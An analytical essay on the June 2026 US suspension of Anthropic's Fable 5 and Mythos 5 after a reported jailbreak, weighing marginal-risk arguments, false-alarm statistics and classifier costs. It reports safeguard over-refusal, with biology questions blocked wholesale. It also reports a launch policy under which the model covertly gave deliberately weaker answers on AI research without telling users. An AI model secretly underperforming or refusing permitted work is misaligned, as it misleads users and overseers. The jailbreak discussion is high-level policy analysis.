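Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations among those who had tested these safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

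The government knew that the launch was coming. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said Jassy had first mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. Axios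 reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

Accounts of the next day contradict each other. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to the company denies this, and another says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Part of the disagreement may come from Amodei's argument that the bypass was too narrow to matter, which officials could have taken as a refusal.

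The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

### An export control on a hosted model

The directive was an export control that required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the directive applied to a Canadian programmer in Seattle, for example, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

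Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who could have kept their access. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Lawyers and policy analysts doubted that an export directive was the right instrument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that export rules already cover software but assume that one party transfers an identifiable item to another. People who use a hosted model send it questions and get answers, so the "export" could be the weights, each answer or the underlying ability. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had been clear that it controlled the weights. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because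 American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

### What was known of the evidence

Amazon has said little beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Most of what the public knows about the researchers' findings therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models restored, and from experts who sided with it.

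Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its first statement, on 12 June, the company had described the flaws as minor and already known, and had not mentioned the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

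Officials saw the same findings as a national security threat. According to Politico's account, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Amodei's arguments did not persuade them because they felt they had "proof". They did not publish it, and Anthropic says that the directive gave no specific details and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

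Two other reports suggest that the government may have had concerns beyond the jailbreak. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published on 13 June, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source was one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Albergotti's article for a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but the article does not report that.

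The group may have been one of Anthropic's own partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* summarises a WIRED report that names SK Telecom, which denies any such ties. The White House told Axios that a couple of weeks earlier it had threatened export controls over a case of this kind. A source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic cut off the firm without any threat.

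The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. The worry about SK Telecom isn't evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, because a company with permission to use Mythos doesn't need a jailbreak.

In the second report, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Rudd had been describing an authorised test, but many people who shared the remark online took it to describe an intrusion. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that an editor at The Economist, who had helped to spread the quotation, later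 complained that it had lost its context.

The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* gives a milder account of the same test. One unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment. The Associated Press did not report that the test led to the directive. The test is evidence about what someone might gain by removing all of Fable 5's protections, but nobody has publicly claimed that Amazon's researchers did nearly that much.

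### Marginal risk against capability

Anthropic's case against the directive was an argument about marginal risk:

1. The bypass let people find certain software flaws and, once, see how to exploit a flaw.
2. Other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, can do the same without a bypass.
3. Anyone who wanted this help could therefore already get it.
4. So withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little harm.

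Hoefer contrasts this with capability-based control, in which a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction whether or not other models have it. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may get that proof too late. Capability-based control is also easier to apply, since officials only need to test one model. Judging marginal risk would require up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model, including foreign ones. The drawback of capability-based control is that it could justify restricting nearly every frontier model, since nearly all of them have some ability that an official could call sensitive.

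The argument from irreversibility is weaker for Fable 5 than for a model with published weights. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own servers and was able to withdraw it within hours. But after the withdrawal, an attacker who had already found a flaw would still know about it, and a rival could have saved Fable 5's answers to train an imitation. The argument hardly applies to abilities that Fable 5 shared with Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, because those abilities had already spread.

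Officials also considered marginal risk. One told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. This implies that Mythos offers something new, and Anthropic agrees. Its June post describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic compared what the bypass had released with what other models could do, while officials made that comparison for everything the safeguards were meant to block. Which comparison matters depends on how often a narrow bypass leads to a broad one. Amazon's report was a serious warning if researchers who get one forbidden answer can usually get the rest with a few more days' work, but it described a minor fault if narrow bypasses nearly always stay narrow. Neither side published evidence on how often narrow bypasses lead to broad ones.

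### Comparisons that would have tested the claim

Kapoor and colleagues designed their marginal-risk framework for models with downloadable weights, but its steps work equally well for a jailbreak. The table applies them to Fable 5.

| Step | What to find out about Fable 5 | What was public by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack whom, for example unskilled criminals attacking small companies | A general national security concern |
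| Existing risk | What those attackers achieve with GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 or ordinary scanning tools, given the same code and budget | Anthropic's tests of other models on the flaws in Amazon's report |
| Existing defences | How many of the flaws already have fixes, and how soon monitoring would catch the attackers | Anthropic's statement that the flaws were already known |
| Added risk | What the attackers achieve on unfamiliar code with the bypassed Fable 5, compared with other models and with Mythos 5 | No test results |
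| Ease of defence | How quickly Anthropic can block the technique, and how much harmless work the block stops | A block in over 99% of cases, with no figure for harmless work |
| Uncertainty | How often testers can extend a narrow bypass to more dangerous tasks | No universal jailbreak found |

Anthropic did make one of these comparisons. It reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws. It lists eight models that produced the same result for the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were not unique to Claude Fable 5. The open letter discussed below makes a similar claim, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

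The comparison can't show that the bypass added nothing, because it used only flaws that Amazon's researchers had already found. A program might have 40 hidden flaws, of which the bypassed Fable 5 can find 30 and an older model ten. If the researchers stop after the five easiest, the older model will match Fable 5 on all five. Models may also have learned about known flaws during training. A fairer test would use code new to all the models, like the comparison that could have settled the argument about Mythos Preview.

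Comparing the bypassed Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would have been the most useful test, because it would have shown how much of the withheld ability the bypass released. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought it was a small part. He told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete attack without human help. He said that Fable 5 could not find every security bug in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon had not claimed it could. His judgement is informed, but it cannot replace a direct comparison of the two models.

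The government had staff who could have done this at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models before release under agreements with developers. Hoefer argues that CAISI lacks a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

### The open letter

On 14 June Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the directive. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and 126 by the time SC Media reported on it, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also set out four conditions for future regulation, which SC Media and Defense One (2026) describe:

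- a basis in scientific evidence
- a democratic rule-making process, with advice from industry and academia
- fair and transparent enforcement, with time to fix problems
- restrictions no wider than public safety requires

The directive met none of these conditions well. Officials kept their evidence private, acted without public consultation and reached a decision within about a day, and the restriction covered citizens of allied countries. A defender of the government could answer that public rule-making takes months and that emergency powers exist for urgent threats. That is a fair reply to the second condition, but it doesn't explain why officials could not publish a summary of their evidence afterwards.

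Some opponents of the directive also criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously called a threat. The letter describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns only what the bypass released. The signatories' broader claim would be a reason to lift the restrictions on Mythos 5 too, and it needs much more evidence.

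Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other. One tension is that if other models are as good as Fable 5 at finding flaws, attackers gain little from Fable 5, but suspending it also does little harm to defenders.

### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for a little over 18 days. Anthropic described it as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who could still use the company's other models, including Opus 4.8. Most of them therefore lost only what Fable 5 did better than the next best model and had the trouble of switching without notice, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

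Security teams lost less from the suspension of Fable 5 than the letter implies, since its classifiers already refused so much security work that specialists had joked about it on launch day. They did lose its help with ordinary programming, where better code means fewer flaws. The loss of Mythos 5 was probably worse for the few organisations that had it. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) describes a setback for South Korean agencies and companies that had just joined Glasswing. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the restriction also affected the NSA, whose job includes defending American systems.

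The suspension will also have lasting effects. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended it. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries should not depend on American AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A model that a foreign government can switch off in an afternoon is less attractive for a hospital or bank to build on, even if the government never does it again.

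### What changed before access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, whom Anthropic describes as a set of US organisations and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as government organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had meanwhile received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

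Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had worked on with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the directive, but only Anthropic has reported it.

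The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right about marginal risk, the classifier inconveniences programmers and barely hinders attackers. It does more good if officials were right to fear that attackers could build on the technique, because it keeps them from using it as a starting point.

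Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It started a programme through which outside researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Jailbreak reports as an indicator

The lifting of the controls does not show that they had been unnecessary. They were a false positive only if Fable 5 would not have caused serious harm with the safeguards it had on 9 June, and that version was never restored. The new classifier does not prove that the old version was dangerous either, because Anthropic was losing business every day and had good reason to accept the change whatever it thought of the risk.

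The lack of known harm doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, but by then people had been using Fable 5 for less than four days, too short a time for most attackers to find a bypass, use it and be noticed.

The case is also a poor test of the indicator because the jailbreak may not explain the whole decision. The directive covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable 5's full safeguards, so bypassing them did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because the two products share a model, or because they were worried about who was using it. The early return of Mythos 5 to American organisations fits the second explanation.

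The existence of a jailbreak is almost useless for telling dangerous models from safe ones, because all current models appear to have one. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and many outside experts agree that all current models can be jailbroken in some way. As Anthropic objected at the time, a rule that withdrew any model with a known narrow jailbreak would withdraw all of them.

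A jailbreak report gives officials weaker evidence of danger when the model's safeguards also block many harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a developer blocks 20 kinds of request and ten are dangerous, a bypass that unlocks one kind at random has a 50% chance of unlocking a dangerous one. If the developer blocks 100 kinds, including the same ten, the chance falls to 10%. The real drop would be smaller because attackers aim for the dangerous kinds.

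A measure of severity would be more informative. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting one, and Anthropic's proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

The first criterion is the same as marginal risk. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the last two, since Anthropic had told officials that the technique was relatively simple. The proposal does not specify how to combine the four scores. If developers add them, a simple, well-known jailbreak that adds no capability could look moderately serious. Multiplying them would avoid this, because a jailbreak with no capability gain would then score zero.

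The suspension could also make jailbreak reports a less reliable indicator, because the number of reports could fall even if the number of jailbreaks did not. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the directive might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Researchers who find a bypass may also hesitate to report it if doing so could shut down a product their own company has invested in. Amazon employees were soon joking that their employer had "snitched".

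Without waiting for an attack, developers could at least test whether narrow jailbreaks lead to broad ones. Anthropic's new reporting programme will presumably collect many narrow bypasses. A team could spend a fixed time on each, say two weeks, trying to extend it to more dangerous tasks on a private copy of the model with the original safeguards. If the team succeeded with 40 bypasses out of 100, officials would have grounds to treat the next report like Amazon's as urgent. If it succeeded with only one, officials could usually leave the model running while the developer fixed the fault.

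## When a false alarm is worth its cost

In June 2026 nobody knew how often a jailbreak report like Amazon's comes before serious harm. Officials and developers usually have to act without knowing this kind of thing, so some of the systems they restrict will be harmless. Those restrictions may still be sensible, just as a surgeon may be right to remove a mole that proves harmless. We can judge both decisions by how likely the harm seemed, how bad it would have been, and how much of a burden the operation or restriction imposed.

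### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build 1,000 comparable systems and that 20 of them would cause a certain serious harm if released, a base rate of 2%. An indicator flags 90% of those 20 systems and 30% of the other 980. That makes 18 true alarms and 294 false ones, so only 18 of the 312 flagged systems, or about 5.8%, would cause the harm.

For a general formula, we can write π for the base rate, s for the share of harmful systems that the indicator flags, and f for the share of harmless systems that it flags. Flagged harmful systems then make up sπ of the total, and flagged harmless systems make up f(1 − π). The probability p that a flagged system is harmful is

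p = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Doctors use the same formula to interpret screening tests, and *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner, 2023) compares regulators' false alarms with the errors of diagnostic tests.

The indicator in the example catches nine out of ten harmful systems, but about 94% of its alarms are false, because harmless systems outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. The formula is easier to interpret when we write it in terms of odds:

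p / (1 − p) = (s / f) × π / (1 − π)

An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by s/f. In the example, s/f is 3, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 3:49. Validating the indicator means estimating s and f.

### When a restriction pays

On average, it pays to restrict a flagged system when

p × e × H > C

where H is the harm that a harmful system would do, e is the share of that harm that the restriction averts, and C is the cost of the restriction, in the same units as H. The developer and its users pay C whether or not the system was dangerous.

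Suppose that a restriction averts half the harm (e = 0.5) and that its cost is 1. With p at 5.8%, restriction is worthwhile when H exceeds 1 / (0.058 × 0.5), or about 35 times the cost of restricting one system. The total for all 312 flagged systems gives the same answer, because restricting them has a cost of 312 and averts half the harm from 18 of them, or 9H, which exceeds 312 when H is above about 35.

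Nobody has measured f for most of the indicators in use. The table shows results for different values of f, with s fixed at 90% and the base rate at 2%. The last column applies the same rule to systems that the indicator did not flag, since a few of those are harmful too.

| f | Chance of harm after an alarm | Restricting flagged systems pays if H exceeds | Restricting unflagged systems also pays if H exceeds |
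|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.9% | 7 | 933 |
| 30% | 5.8% | 35 | 688 |
| 80% | 2.2% | 89 | 198 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 100 | 100 |

If we know only that f lies between 5% and 80%, validation can change the decision about a flagged system when H is between about 7 and 89. At an H of 50, for example, restriction is worthwhile only if f is below about 44%. Whatever the value of f in that range, the developer should release the system at an H of 5 and restrict it at an H of 150. A study of the indicator would not change either decision, so the lack of validation is a weak objection in those cases.

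In the last row f equals s, so the indicator flags harmful and harmless systems equally often. An alarm leaves the probability of harm at the base rate of 2%. Restricting a flagged system can still be worthwhile if H is above 100, but so can restricting an unflagged one. A government that relies on such an indicator can defend the restriction only by the base rate, and has no reason to treat flagged systems differently from the rest.

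The base rate matters at least as much as f. With s at 90% and f at 30%, a base rate of 0.2% raises the break-even harm from 35 to about 335, and a base rate of 10% lowers it to 8. A clean record of 30 releases is compatible with any base rate from zero to about 10%, so we cannot use it to choose among these figures.

Disputes about marginal risk are mostly about e. Anthropic argued that suspending Fable 5 would avert almost no harm, because attackers could get the same help from other models. If e is 0.05 in the example, restriction is worthwhile only when H exceeds about 350.

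### Waiting, irreversible harm and extreme losses

A developer can also restrict a system briefly while collecting evidence, an option the rule omits because it treats restriction as a single decision. Suppose H is 20 and f is equally likely to be 5% or 80%. If f is 5%, a year's restriction averts 2.69 units of harm against a loss of 1, for a net gain of 1.69. If f is 80%, it averts only 0.22, for a net loss of 0.78. Suppose also that a one-month study can show which value is correct, and that the harm would be spread evenly over the year.

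| Choice | Average gain compared with never restricting |
|---|---|
| Hold the system back for a month, then follow the study | 0.81 |
| Release it now, and withdraw it if the study finds that f is 5% | 0.77 |
| Release it now with no way to withdraw it | 0 |

The month's delay is barely better than a release that the developer can reverse. Its advantage over an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, is about 20 times as large. This is a strong argument for holding back weights during a study, but a much weaker one for withholding a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The argument also depends on someone doing the study. A temporary restriction only postpones the decision if it produces no evidence, and restriction can itself hide the outcomes that a study would need.

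Restricting a model can also cause irreversible losses. If a withheld model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, releasing it later does not help the patients who died in the meantime.

The rule is hardest to apply when H is enormous and nobody knows p to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose H is one million times the cost of restriction, and an analyst is 99% confident that p is one in a billion but allows a 1% chance that it is one in a thousand. The average p is then about one in 100,000, almost entirely because of that 1% chance. The expected harm is therefore about 10 times the cost of restriction, so a restriction that averts half of it is worth about five times its cost.

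That may be the right result, because if p really is one in a thousand, releasing the model without restriction is far too risky. But the same reasoning lets anyone justify almost any restriction by naming a large enough catastrophe, and no realistic record of harmless releases could refute them. Critics can also use it to oppose a restriction. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that the withheld model would have prevented a catastrophe of the same size, withholding it causes an expected loss of 10 units, more than the 5 it saves. The decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

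Lowering C is a more practical response because it makes a restriction worthwhile over a much wider range of p. Blocking a few kinds of request sacrifices far less of a model's benefit than withholding the whole model, provided that the safeguard classifier does not also block many harmless requests.

### What safeguard classifiers cost

The best figures on how classifiers affect refusals and computing come from Anthropic, which has published two papers on classifiers it built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, which is a large expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

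*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. The successor needs less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the older system, so it needs about 4% of the older system's computing. If the older system adds 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the successor would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two systems protected different models.

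Most of the reduction in compute comes from checking in two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying anyone. Heim and Koessler make a similar case for using training compute as a first filter.

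When dangerous requests are rare, even a classifier with a very low error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and that the classifier catches 95% of those. If it also flags 0.38% of harmless requests, about one in 400 blocked requests is dangerous. If it flags 0.05%, about one in 54 is. Either rate could be acceptable for weapons, because a blocked user loses one answer and the harm could be thousands of deaths, but not for something like mild profanity.

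### The biology block on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers covered far more: cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Fable 5's answers. At launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be up to 100 times the rate in the 2026 paper, although it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. A blocked request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice.

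Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted this approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, they had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy.

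Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes another test that influenced the company's judgement. Six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease, which suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and none worked without AI for comparison.

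Ordinary users felt the effect immediately. Mint reports that Fable 5 would not answer "Tell me about mitochondria", a school biology topic. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher, got no answer to anything, even "hello". He suspected that the biology in his chat history was triggering the classifier.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) confirms that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It also argued that legitimate and dangerous biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months until the classifier improved.

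The broad block was clearly better than that delay for most people. Programmers got the new model in June, and biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they would have during a delay. The block looks worse compared with a narrower classifier, but Anthropic did not have one ready. It rewrote the rules that define harmless biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.

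That figure also indicates how imprecise the launch version was. If 85 of every 100 blocks disappeared because Anthropic now considers the requests acceptable, at most 15 were for requests it still wants to stop. Many of those 15 are probably harmless too, since Fable 5 still hands over professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says AI's greatest opportunity is in biology and medicine, so the remaining false alarms affect some of the people who could do the most good with the model. Anthropic plans to give them access through vetting.

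Anthropic did not publish the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. It says only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. We therefore know that f fell a great deal but not whether s fell too. The update was almost pure gain if s stayed near its old level, but if s fell substantially, Anthropic gave up some protection for convenience, which might still be worthwhile.

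### Tests of over-refusal

Over-refusal means blocking or refusing harmless requests. An unsigned test from the week of the launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked |
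|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects. The high-school biology result is more informative: Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions, which implies a true rate of at least about 82%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The test's author emphasises that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test also covers only one version of the classifier, in one programming tool.

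These results match Anthropic's account that it blocked nearly all of biology. Within biology, s and f were both close to 100%, as in the last row of the first table, so a block was almost no evidence that a question was dangerous. The classifier separated biology from subjects such as philosophy, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer, so Anthropic was relying on the base rate of dangerous requests in biology as a whole.

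False alarms can do much more harm in some subjects than an average suggests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which normally let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures instead, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A substitute model can prevent most of this harm, so a student with a difficult chemistry question would have lost very little if Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5 refused.

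Most of this over-refusal came from the separate classifiers. In tests on topics such as bias and its general usage policy, Anthropic found that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests.

Anthropic reduced false positives again in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer, partly because people may now use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. In June, Amazon's researchers had used their jailbreak mostly to get Fable 5 to find flaws. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change in what Anthropic counts as dangerous, not from a more accurate classifier. The safety margin also remains wide, since Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless uses and that its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

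### Undisclosed limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. When a classifier detected such work, the model gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

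Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's separate reason for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to produce very few false positives.

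This reasoning covers the number of false positives but not how much harm each one does. A researcher who sees a notice can switch to another model within minutes. One who gets a quietly weakened answer may spend a day looking for a mistake in their own code. Ten visible false alarms that waste ten minutes each would do less harm. Quietly weakening answers also affects people the classifier never flags. Once users know some answers are deliberately poor, they have a reason to doubt every disappointing answer about AI research, and outside testers can't be sure they are measuring the model's real ability.

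Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. In the rule's terms, Howard's objection is that e was low and C was high. Anthropic could answer that its own research has better safeguards, but outsiders have to take much of that on trust.

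Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for biology. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The records on AI restrictions cover only a few years, but regulators of chemicals and public health have been acting on uncertain warnings for much longer, and critics have often accused them of overreacting. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for cases that would support this accusation. They collected 88 alleged false positives, most of them from a few books and reports by critics of regulation.

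A case counted as a real false positive only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list every case with its category, which gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
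| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without government action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were a cancer warning on saccharin, a mass vaccination against swine flu, limits on irradiated food, and extra planting of American corn because of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced and that they are rare compared with false negatives.

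The review is good evidence that critics often call a warning false when it isn't, but much weaker evidence that false positives are rare. Of the 88 cases, 32 had a settled verdict of real or false, and another 32 were undecided. If every undecided case had led to needless regulation, there would be 36 false positives. The 88 cases are also not a random sample of regulations, so they can't show what share of regulations were unnecessary.

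Cox (2007) raised a different objection in *Regulatory False Positives*. He welcomed the idea of counting but argued that the review's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, the reviewers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, some of the 28 real risks belong among the undecided cases.

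The review counts a false alarm as a false positive only if a government acted on it. It excludes the MMR vaccine scare because no government restricted the vaccine, although vaccination rates in Britain fell when parents believed it caused autism, and several large studies found no link. The same definition would exclude OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and Anthropic's block on biology questions, even if the concerns behind them proved unfounded, because the companies made those decisions themselves.

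### What the four false positives cost

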